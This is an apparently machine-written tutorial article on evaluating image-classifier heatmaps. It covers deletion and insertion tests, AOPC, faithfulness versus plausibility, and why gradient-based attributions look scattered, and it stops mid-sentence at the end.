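# Computationally relevant and human-relevant pixels in the evaluation of image explanations

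## Two meanings of a relevant pixel, and how deletion tests work

An image classifier is a program that takes in a digital picture and returns a number, called a score, for each category in a fixed list, such as "greyhound", "goldfish" or "soup bowl". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's settings using labelled pictures, often more than a million of them. In many networks the scores add up to one, and people read them as probabilities. In three examples from Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network called VGG-16 gave 35% to "greyhound" for a photograph of a dog, 50% to "soup bowl" for a bowl of ramen, and 70% to "eel" for a photograph of an octopus.

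No programmer wrote down the rules that led to "eel", and reading the network's settings one by one does not reveal them. Researchers therefore compute a heatmap, an array that scores each pixel of one image for its importance to one decision of the classifier. Laid over the image in colour, the heatmap shows which areas counted. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use a photograph of several sheep in which a network detected a cow. The heatmap for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

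An attribution method computes a heatmap from a classifier and an image. There are many such methods, and they disagree. In Molnar's example of a dog sitting behind a book, two methods highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while a third highlights only the book. Nobody has a list of correct heatmaps to check them against. The usual substitute is a deletion test, which replaces the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls. But the pixels that change the score most are often scattered single points that mean nothing to a person. A heatmap can therefore do well on the test but explain little to its reader, or do badly even though it highlights the right object.

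### A stroke that is not there

A pixel can be relevant to a model's computation or to a person, and a handwritten digit shows the difference. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compares three heatmaps of the same handwritten 3. The first is random noise. The second marks every pixel of the digit and nothing else, as a person would if asked to colour in the 3. The third comes from an attribution method, and its high values lie on the horizontal bar in the middle and on an empty patch at the left.

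The empty patch matters because an 8 contains nearly all the ink of a 3, plus the strokes that close its loops on the left. Someone who knows where the ink of the 3 is, but not that the paper beside it is blank, cannot rule out an 8 or a 9. So the mask of the whole digit does not explain why the classifier answered "3", even though it looks like the tidiest of the three heatmaps.

Bach and colleagues (2015) tested this on a trained network in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their images ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped its colour. They computed heatmaps for 1,011 threes and 983 fours, then flipped only pixels outside the digit, starting with those that had the highest scores. The network's score for the true digit fell fast, and the threes turned into eights, which showed that the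 network had been using blank pixels as evidence. For the same reason, they refused to grade heatmaps by their overlap with the digit.

A pixel is computationally relevant if its value contributes to the classifier's output or if changing it alters that output. It is human-relevant if a person would use it, mark it or need to see it in order to recognise what the image shows. A pixel can be relevant in either sense without being relevant in the other. A hand-drawn mask can also miss pixels that are relevant in both senses, because it records only what people point at, which is just part of what they use. For example, people, like the classifier, need the gap at the left of a 3 to stay blank in order to read the digit, but few would think of marking it.

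Computational relevance is itself ambiguous, since it can mean how much the output changes when an input changes slightly or how much the input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar adds $10 to the prediction if it goes into the second investment, but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet the first investment supplies $105,000 of the predicted total and the second only $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by effect per dollar and the first by total contribution, and both rankings are correct.

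Attribution methods differ in this respect. Some compute the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Others try to divide the classifier's actual score among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, does this by redistributing the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that the pixel values add up to the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) give the example of a scooter photograph in the journal version of their paper. A gradient heatmap can put high values on empty street, because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter". The heatmap correctly describes how the network would respond to such changes, but it poorly explains why this picture scored as a scooter.

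### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard names for two virtues of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility, come from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A heatmap is faithful if it accurately shows what the classifier uses, and plausible if it agrees with what people expect to matter. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with highlights that people drew, or by asking people.

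An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the program reached it. They also doubt that measuring whether explanations help users can establish whether the explanations are faithful. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not describe how the system works.

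They argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that the test should not use human-made labels, because these bring in beliefs about what the model ought to do, and an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. Evidence from images fits this advice. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) compares heatmaps with regions that people marked and finds cases where the top-ranked pixels lie well inside the marked region, yet keeping only those pixels does not preserve the network's confidence.

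Nobody can observe a large network's decision process in a form that could be compared directly with an explanation, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point about language models, and it applies equally to image models. For heatmaps, the proxy is nearly always some form of deletion.

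### The deletion test, step by step

If the heatmap has found the pixels that support the classifier's decision, destroying those pixels should undermine that decision. Samek and colleagues turned this idea into the following general procedure.

1. Rank. Sort the locations in the image by their heatmap values, highest first. A location can be a single pixel or the centre of a small window.
2. Replace. Overwrite the highest-ranked location with something uninformative. This replacement is the fill, and it may be black, a mean colour, random noise, a blur or a generated patch.
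3. Record. Run the damaged image through the classifier and write down the score for the original category. Then overwrite the next location as well, without restoring the one before, and record again.
4. Average. Repeat this over many images and average the results.

The result is a curve that starts at the score of the intact image and ideally drops steeply. The procedure is called pixel-flipping when it changes one pixel at a time, as Bach and colleagues did with their digits, and region perturbation when it changes a small window or segment at each step. Samek and colleagues used windows of 9 by 9 pixels, roughly the size of the filters in their networks, and filled them with random values. They ran 100 steps, enough to replace 15.7% of the picture, and repeated each run ten times to even out the effect of the random values.

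To compare two heatmaps they needed one number per curve. They took the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(0)}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for the category being tested, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC is the average drop in the score over the steps of the test. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero because the image has not been changed yet.

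In an invented example, a picture of a goldfish starts with a score of 0.90, and three deletions in the order given by a heatmap lower it to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The drops from the starting score are 0 (before any deletion), 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and their mean, the AOPC, is 0.45. Deleting three random locations might instead lower the score to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, for an AOPC of about 0.09. Almost any damage lowers the score a little, so a heatmap gets credit only for the drop beyond what random deletion causes.

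Petsiuk and colleagues measured the area under the curve, so low values are good in their version of the test. With the same classifier, images, steps and fill, the two measures rank heatmaps in the same order from best to worst, because AOPC is the average starting score minus the average height of the curve, and the starting score does not depend on the heatmap. In practice, the tests differ in where they stop. Samek and colleagues stopped with most of the picture intact, while Petsiuk and colleagues set a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step until the whole image was black.

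The result of a deletion test can depend on how many pixels are deleted. Ancona and colleagues compared two heatmaps of a handwritten 0 by deleting one pixel at a time. The first heatmap came from a method that blanks each pixel separately and records the change in score. The second came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and it gave high values to the empty space inside the 0. The score changed faster with the one-pixel method at first, but Integrated Gradients was ahead after about 20 deletions. Ancona and colleagues explain that no single white pixel in the middle of a 0 matters much, but many of them together do, so the two methods measure different things.

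Every deletion test assumes that each pixel makes its own contribution, more or less independently of the rest, because ranking pixels in one list requires it. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as the assumption behind tests that erase parts of an input, but are careful not to endorse it. Ancona and colleagues proved a related result. Unless the network behaves like a plain weighted sum, none of the methods they compared can score pixels so that, for groups of every size, a group's scores add up to the effect of deleting it. When pixels work in combination, a single score for each cannot fully describe their effect, so even the best heatmap loses some information.

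### Insertion, and the order of removal

The insertion test of Petsiuk and colleagues reverses the deletion test. It starts from a blank or blurred picture, restores the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's score rises. A larger area under the curve of this score counts as a better result for the heatmap. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with the ResNet50 network, they report deletion areas from 0.108 for their own method to 0.142 for a method that slides an occluding window over the picture. The insertion areas for the same two methods are 0.727 and 0.662.

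Either test can also run in the opposite order. Deletion usually removes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), but it can also remove the least relevant first (LeRF), in which case the score should stay almost unchanged for as long as possible if the heatmap is good. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes MoRF and LeRF as the two most common strategies for testing faithfulness.

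| Test | Starts from | Changes first | Curve of a good heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, most relevant first | the original image | deletes the highest-ranked pixels | falls early |
| Deletion, least relevant first | the original image | deletes the lowest-ranked pixels | stays high until late |
| Insertion, most relevant first | a blank or blurred image | restores the highest-ranked pixels | rises early |
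| Insertion, least relevant first | a blank or blurred image | restores the lowest-ranked pixels | stays low until late |

This table contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Restoring only the hundred best pixels produces the same image as removing all the others. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) concludes that inserting the most relevant pixels first gives the same result as deleting the least relevant first, provided both tests use the same fill and change one pixel at a time until every pixel has been changed. Under the same conditions, inserting the least relevant pixels first gives the same result as deleting the most relevant first.

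Petsiuk and colleagues run both of their tests with the most relevant pixels first, so neither duplicates the other. They also use a different fill for each test. Restoring an oval patch on a plain grey canvas can lead a classifier to label the image "balloon" with high confidence, so for insertion they start with a heavily blurred copy of the picture, which has no sharp edges to cause such errors. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can recognize a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail, so the score hardly moves. They therefore delete with a constant colour. Both choices are sensible, but they show that a deletion score depends jointly on the heatmap, the network and the fill.

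*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats the later deletion and insertion tests as variations on pixel-flipping and warns that they share its flaws. The tests are still widely used, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) even trains a system to produce heatmaps that do well on them. This makes those flaws matter more, because such a system will learn to produce whatever the tests reward by mistake.

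### The case for testing without people

The designers of these tests knew that people can judge a heatmap at a glance, but chose not to use that ability. Samek and colleagues wanted to know which regions are relevant to a given classifier, so they did not try to imitate human judgement, which depends on attention and a sense of what stands out. They write that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match intuition or focus on the object. For example, a network trained without any 3s cannot have learned that the missing stroke on the left matters, so a heatmap that does not highlight the missing stroke would be correct, even if it looked odd.

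The journal version gives three reasons why the object's outline is the wrong standard for evaluating an explanation. Water behind a boat can be good evidence for "boat", but it lies outside the outline. An outline also treats all pixels of the object alike, although an eye may provide as much evidence as a large patch of fur. Finally, some pixels are evidence against a category, which an outline cannot show.

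Petsiuk and colleagues make a similar argument, with more emphasis on causes. At the time, most researchers compared heatmaps with boxes or regions that people had drawn around objects. This measures only how well a heatmap matches the annotators' choices. A network might recognise cows by the grass they stand on, or use the road in a photograph to identify a car. A heatmap that highlights the road would then score worse against a box drawn around the car, even though it correctly shows what the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that evaluation without people is fairer to the classifier, free of human bias, and cheaper.

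Ancona and colleagues describe the same bias from the viewer's side. Someone who inspects heatmaps by eye will favour those that match their expectations over those that may reflect the network more closely. In their example of a 0, the Integrated Gradients heatmap was less scattered and seemed to make sense, since the absence of ink in the middle is a good clue for a 0. A viewer might have been tempted to call it better on looks alone.

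These arguments establish that agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The claim that a deletion test measures faithfulness needs separate support, because a test can leave out human judgment and still be inaccurate.

The designers of these tests still relied partly on human expectations. Petsiuk and colleagues also ran the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a heatmap falls inside a box that people drew around the object, though they stress that a good result may have little to do with causes in the network. Their method masks the image in coarse, smooth blobs, partly because masking pixels independently can change the score erratically. This makes its heatmaps smooth regardless of how the network uses single pixels. Samek and colleagues held that a good heatmap should be sparse and orderly, and they used the size of the compressed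 heatmap file as an extra measure of quality. Readers can reasonably prefer such heatmaps, but if a network draws on scattered evidence, an accurate heatmap will also be scattered and will compress badly.

### Three possible causes of a mismatch

A deletion test leaves human judgement out by design, so a mismatch with human judgement does not by itself undermine the test. If the test favours a heatmap full of stray dots over one that outlines the car, that result is within what its designers allowed. The mismatch is still a symptom, however, and it can have three quite different causes.

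The network may use evidence that people do not use. The dots or the patch of road did raise the score, so a heatmap that highlights them is correct and should do well on the deletion test. If people object to the network using this evidence, the remedy is to train it on other data or in another way, because a prettier heatmap would only hide the problem.

Alternatively, the heatmap may be wrong about what the network uses. In that case, the network relied on the car, but the attribution method assigned its high values elsewhere, perhaps because it measured the effects of tiny changes when it should have measured whole contributions. Deletion tests are meant to detect this fault, and the remedy is a better attribution method.

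The deletion itself may also damage the image. A photograph peppered with black or random pixels is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything the network trained on, so the network's output is unreliable. The score may collapse even if the deleted pixels had nothing to do with the original decision. Samek and colleagues knew that random fill takes images away from the training data, but used it to treat all regions equally and avoid the biases of a modelled fill. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) is much more critical of such shifts, arguing that they often let inferior heatmaps rank highest. The remedy in this case is to fix the test, either by choosing a different fill or by training the network on damaged images.

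A falling curve does not show which of these causes produced it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who devised Integrated Gradients, reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that they could think of no empirical test that separates the effects of disturbing the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They based their design on mathematical axioms instead. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) still called the inability to identify the source of an error a central obstacle in the field. Separating the causes requires experiments that vary one and hold the other two fixed. For instance, researchers can plant the evidence in advance, so that they know the right answer, or retrain the network on images with the same pixels missing.

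## Why the pixels that matter most to a network can be scattered

The highest-scoring pixels in a heatmap can be scattered even when the network is accurate and the attribution method is correct. They can also be scattered because the method measures the wrong quantity, or because the network has learned patterns that people do not see. An example with four pixels is enough to show the first possibility.

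### Neighbouring pixels that cancel

Suppose that pixels a and b lie side by side and form one patch, and that c and d form another. An invented classifier gives a category the raw score

$$f = 10a - 9b + 3c + 3d$$

Suppose a network computes its raw score, the number it later converts into a probability, as 10a − 9b + 3c + 3d, where a, b, c and d are pixel values. This score can be negative, but it is 7 when all four pixels have the value 1. Gradient times input, an attribution method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, then gives 10 to a, −9 to b, and 3 each to c and d. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) explains that when a classifier is a weighted sum, these products are exactly the terms it adds up. Yet the pixel with the highest attribution, a, is in the patch that contributes less to the score, since {a, b} adds only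 1 and {c, d} adds 6.

The large weights are possible because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value. As long as a equals b, weights of 10 and −9 give the same score as weights of 1 and 0, or of 0.5 and 0.5. Training on such photographs fixes the sum of the two weights but hardly constrains the difference between them. The network may also have a good use for that difference, because 10a − 9b is the same as

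$$0.5(a + b) + 9.5(a - b)$$

The first term measures the brightness of the patch, and the second measures the contrast between its two pixels. Contrast reveals edges, so large weights of opposite sign are useful wherever edges matter. In a flat patch the contrast is zero, so the second term adds nothing to the score, but it still accounts for most of the 10 and the −9 in the heatmap.

Cancellation does not always dominate. Grabska-Barwińska trained a weighted-sum classifier on handwritten digits, and in her heatmap for an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels counted in favour of "3". In deep networks, however, cancellation can make some attribution methods unstable. Samek and colleagues describe the problem for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose basic rule shares the relevance of a neuron, one of the network's small units, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.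 This means dividing by the total contribution, which is small when the contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contributed 10 and −9.99, the total is 0.01, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes 1,000 to the first input and −999 to the second.

One fix is to add a small constant to the total. Another is to handle the positive and negative contributions separately. With the settings that Samek and colleagues used for the second, a neuron with a relevance of 1 and contributions of 10 and −9 passes 2 to the first input and −1 to the second. These values add up to 1, as 10 and −9 do, but the heatmap looks much less scattered. How scattered a heatmap looks therefore depends partly on the rule used to divide relevance among the inputs.

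A deletion test on the four pixels replaces each deleted pixel with 0. The table shows the score after each step and the AOPC, which is the average drop in score.

| Order of deletion | Scores | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, c, d, b | 7, −3, −6, −9, 0 | 9.2 |
| c, d, a, b | 7, 4, 1, −9, 0 | 6.4 |
| {c, d}, then {a, b} | 7, 1, 0 | 4.33 |
| {a, b}, then {c, d} | 7, 6, 0 | 2.67 |

Deleting single pixels favors the order that starts with a, while deleting whole patches favors the order that starts with {c, d}. The first two values are not comparable with the last two because the number of steps differs. Only the size of the deleted piece has changed, while the heatmap and the classifier are the same.

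Deleting a alone lowers the score by 10, which is more than the whole score. Lost brightness accounts for only 0.5 of that drop, and the other 9.5 comes from a new edge between a and b. Grabska-Barwińska describes the same problem in real networks. Removing individual pixels creates patterns with high spatial frequencies, where brightness changes sharply over very short distances, and these tend to ruin the network's performance wherever they lie. As a control, she also deletes pixels using a heatmap that the same method computed for a different photograph. That heatmap is just as grainy but unrelated to the picture being tested, so only the difference between the two results counts.

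The single-pixel test correctly measures a fall of 10 in the score when a is removed and b is kept. But photographs hardly ever contain b without a, so the fall is a poor guide to why this image scored 7.

### Pixels that can replace each other

Redundancy can make important pixels look useless. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two pixel values, f = max(a, b), and both values are 1. Setting either pixel to 0 leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A method that sets one pixel at a time to 0 therefore gives each an importance of zero, although the score depends entirely on the two of them.

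Many parts of a photograph can substitute for one another as evidence. If any piece of fur is good enough evidence for "dog", deleting one piece changes the score little. Only pixels without a substitute, such as a pixel with a large cancelling weight, still change the score on their own, and these may be few and far apart. Redundancy can therefore make a heatmap look scattered, because the replaceable pixels between them show little effect. It also means that a small share of the pixels may be enough for a confident decision, which is the idea behind sufficient input subsets.

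In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) note that masking regions one at a time misses interactions between them. Some methods, including that of Petsiuk and colleagues, therefore mask many regions at random and compare the results. In the two-pixel example, suppose that each random mask keeps each pixel with probability one half. The average score is 1 when pixel a is kept and 0.5 when it is masked, so a now gets credit, and so does b.

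The credit shrinks quickly as the number of substitutes grows. With ten interchangeable pixels, deleting one matters only if the mask also deletes the other nine, which happens with probability 1/512. Each pixel then gets a credit of about 0.002, although the ten together supply the whole score. Dividing the score equally would give each pixel 0.1, and blanking them one at a time gives each 0. All three values are correct, and they differ because each method measures something different.

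Gradients handle substitutes even worse. If a is 1.00 and b is 0.99, the gradient of max(a, b) is 1 for a and 0 for b, so the heatmap assigns all the importance to a, even though no viewer could tell the two pixels apart. Yet deleting a lowers the score by only 0.01.

### Small changes and whole contributions

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a pixel. As the investment example showed, this can differ from what the pixel contributes, and the way neural networks are built makes the difference larger. Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. As the gradient is computed backward through the network, it passes through units whose input was positive and stops at all others. Changing a unit's input from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore blocks the gradient completely, even though it hardly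 changes what the unit contributes to the score.

Samek and colleagues conclude that gradient heatmaps mostly pick up local features and few that belong to the object as a whole. Their deletion tests gave this some support. With a classifier trained on scenes from MIT Places, gradient heatmaps at first did clearly better than a random deletion order on test images from the same collection, but they did worse than random on scenes from a different collection, SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images lay outside the training data, in a region where training had not properly shaped the small variations in the score.

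A gradient can also miss a pixel's contribution. Suppose the score is the sum of pixels a and b, capped at 1, and both pixels are 1. A slight change in either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Muzellec and colleagues report that gradients often vanish when the score is close to its maximum, and that Integrated Gradients and similar methods only partly solve this. Grabska-Barwińska follows a common practice of taking the gradient of the raw score instead of the probability, because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1.

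Raw scores have a problem of their own, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) set out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A network usually converts the raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

If we add the same quantity g to the raw score of every category, the factor $e^g$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities don't change. But g can depend on the pixels in any way, and its gradient becomes part of every heatmap that uses raw scores.

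In the four-pixel example, we could add 50d to f and to the raw score of every rival category without changing any prediction. Gradient times input would then give d a value of 53 instead of 3 and rank it first. A deletion test that records raw scores would confirm the new ranking, because deleting d would now lower f by 53. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests record probabilities or accuracy.

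Gradients of the training error take the softmax into account, but they too can change greatly while the network's output barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the error. The ripple changes the error by at most ε, but it can change the gradient for a pixel by up to mε. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, a change too small to notice in the output can shift the gradient by 10. These constructions prove only what is possible. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradients of ordinary networks have a good deal of structure, which they regard as a puzzle.

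### Checkerboards and fine grain

Some of the dots in a gradient heatmap form a regular grid because of the way networks shrink an image. One technique is max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, often four. When the gradient passes back through a group of four, the largest value receives all of it and the other three receive nothing. Average-pooling, which keeps the mean, gives each of the four a quarter.

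Another technique is to move a filter more than one pixel at a time. The size of the step is called the stride. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. In two dimensions, it covers each pixel one, two or four times, in a checkerboard pattern.

Muzellec and colleagues found clear checkerboard patterns in the gradients of a ResNet50 network wherever it used max-pooling. The fine-grained part of the gradient increased sharply at each of these operations, and it was much weaker when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. They saw a similar trend in an untrained ResNet50, which had learned nothing about dogs or cars, so this part of the pattern must come from the architecture.

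Grabska-Barwińska makes a recommendation that seems to contradict this. She applied heatmaps to photographs for which they had not been computed, to see how much damage their texture alone would do. Heatmaps from the layers of ResNet-50 just before a strided reduction were especially damaging. She saw no such effect in VGG-16, which uses max-pooling before every reduction, so she recommends max-pooling for interpretability. Muzellec and colleagues compared max-pooling with average-pooling, while Grabska-Barwińska compared it with strides without pooling. The two results are compatible if average-pooling gives the smoothest gradients, strides without pooling the roughest, and max-pooling something in between. The networks may also have differed, since her ResNet-50 has a single max-pooling step near the input, while Muzellec and colleagues describe several between the later blocks.

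Fine grain can be filtered out, whatever its source. Muzellec and colleagues treat the gradient as a sum of coarse and fine waves and discard those above a cut-off frequency. To test whether the discarded part mattered, they used the gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. The filtered gradient predicted this almost as well as the full one, and much better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise, so they conclude that the fine grain is mostly noise.

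They then measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. For ResNet50, filtering raised the plain gradient heatmap's score from 0.18 to 0.28, and that of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, from 0.23 to 0.37. The method of Petsiuk and colleagues scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took less than one second.

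These gains are weaker evidence than they look. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off for each network and method by maximising the same faithfulness score, although on different images from those in the final test. A second measure, which correlates heatmap values with the effect of deleting random sets of pixels, hardly changed. They explain this by showing that the measure is biased towards fine grain: even random heatmaps score higher if they are grainy enough. A third measure, the stability of the heatmap when the image changes slightly, improved for most methods without any tuning. Since the faithfulness score combines insertion and deletion, much of its improvement may come from insertion, where heatmaps that restore connected areas score higher.

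The four-pixel example suggests another reason for caution, which is that a smoothed heatmap can be right about patches but wrong about individual pixels. Averaging the gradient within each patch turns 10, −9, 3, 3 into 0.5, 0.5, 3, 3. The patch totals of 1 and 6 are correct, but the smoothed heatmap implies that deleting pixel a lowers the output by 0.5, when it actually lowers it by 10.

Fine grain in a heatmap therefore has two sources. Some of it comes from large cancelling weights, which are part of the network's computation, so a heatmap of single pixels ought to show it. The rest comes from strides and pooling. This part is real in a narrow sense, because the network does respond more to tiny changes at some positions than at others, but as an explanation of the decision it is an artefact of using gradients. The position of the dots depends on the grid and on which of four similar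 values happened to be largest, and has little to do with what the picture shows.

### Patterns that people do not perceive

All of this could happen even in a network that relied on the same things as people, but networks also learn from patterns that people do not perceive. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people overlook the change, even though it makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many standard image collections contain "non-robust features". These patterns predict the category very well, but they mean nothing to people and a tiny change can destroy them.

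*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a new network only on pictures that look mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A person who learned from these pictures would learn nonsense, but the new network went on to classify ordinary photographs well. The imperceptible changes must have contained something that real cats have too.

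*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this experiment. In the first, the false labels are random, so only the hidden pattern in a picture gives a clue to its label. In the second, the visible content also goes with the false label, so a network could learn to call dogs cats, yet the networks still learned the hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the training pictures. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, so non-robust features are genuine evidence for classifying those images.

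This evidence looks like noise to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) contrasts it with robust features, which have distinguishable edges and meaningful combinations of colours. People may miss this evidence because their eyesight is not sharp enough, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole image. If a network bases a decision on such a pattern, an accurate heatmap of that decision will also look like noise.

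Two later papers limit this explanation's scope. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* points out that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than using predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. A network may respond to a small pattern that looks meaningless by itself but accompanies, and helps to signal, something a person would recognise. In that case, the dots in a heatmap might be more interpretable than they appear.

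A scattered heatmap could therefore show learned evidence that people cannot see, or the rough gradients of a network that relies on ordinary features. We cannot tell which by looking at the heatmap. The untrained ResNet50 shows that some fine grain has nothing to do with learning, and the experiments with false labels show that networks can use evidence that looks like noise. We cannot work out from either result how much of a given heatmap is learned evidence and how much is rough gradients.

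### Texture

Texture is a different case, because people can see it but give it less weight than networks do. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, often answered with the texture's category, while people more often went by the shape. When a network recognises an animal by its skin, the evidence is spread over the animal's surface, and any part of that surface can substitute for another. Samek and colleagues point out more generally that the evidence for a category need not have a location at all, since the overall statistics of an image can indicate the category.

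Whether networks depend on texture is in dispute. The experiment with mixed pictures shows which cue networks follow when shape and texture conflict, but in ordinary photographs the two agree. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy the networks lost. It found no inherent bias towards texture but a strong reliance on local shape, which modern training methods can reduce considerably.

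Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the comparison was unfair. A large loss of accuracy may mean that the network relied heavily on shape, or only that the operation which removed shape did more damage to the pictures. They therefore tried to match the damage. For each degree of distortion they computed J, the spread between the averages of the categories divided by the spread within the categories, using a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements. The damage is then

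$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{distorted}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were altered. Jiang and colleagues applied this measure to 800 photographs in 16 categories, using blur to remove texture and a warped grid to remove shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

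The matching is an improvement, but the conclusion still depends on blur and the SDI. Blur doesn't remove only texture. In the paper's own check, it also reduced one of the two measures of shape to 0.57 of its original value. The SDI depends on which measurements go into it, although three alternative measures of damage gave broadly similar trends. The dispute matters less for heatmaps, because local shape and texture are both small-scale evidence that can occur in many places at once. A network that relies on either could have an accurate heatmap made up of many separate spots where a person would draw one outline.

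### Do robust or newer networks look at images more as people do?

If non-robust features cause part of the scatter, training a network to ignore them should make its heatmaps clearer. Adversarial training does this by altering the training images to fool the network and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Citing earlier work, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports that the heatmaps of such networks are less grainy and follow structures that people find salient. Researchers call this effect perceptually aligned gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from face recognition, where an attacker follows a network's gradients to reconstruct a person's face. When the network has been adversarially trained, those gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

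Methods other than adversarial training can also have this effect. In his thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) links human-like explanations to robustness in general, and especially to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. Srinivas and Fleuret obtained clearer gradients either by penalizing large gradients during training or by using score-matching, which trains the gradient of each raw score to point towards more typical images of the category.

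Srinivas and Fleuret also trained a network to do the opposite of score-matching. All their networks classified small photographs into 100 categories. The ordinary network was right 78.0% of the time, the one with the gradient penalty 76.6%, the opposite one 74.9% and the score-matched one 72.2%. The opposite network had the noisiest gradients but was more accurate than the score-matched network, so clear gradients do not indicate a better classifier.

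Srinivas and Fleuret then used the gradients of all four networks as heatmaps for the ordinary network. They deleted the pixels each heatmap ranked least relevant first and recorded how accurate the ordinary network remained. It stayed more accurate with gradients from the score-matched network and the one with the penalty than with its own. This suggests that much of the scatter in an ordinary gradient heatmap is an error about which pixels the network can do without. But the other networks' heatmaps could have scored better without being more faithful, because following a smoother heatmap may mean deleting connected areas of background, which damages an image less than deleting scattered points.

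Training for robustness brings networks closer to human perception only to a limited extent. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* by generating images that a network accepts. They started with random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of a chosen category, such as "cat". Then they measured in how many independent directions the accepted images varied, using the ratio

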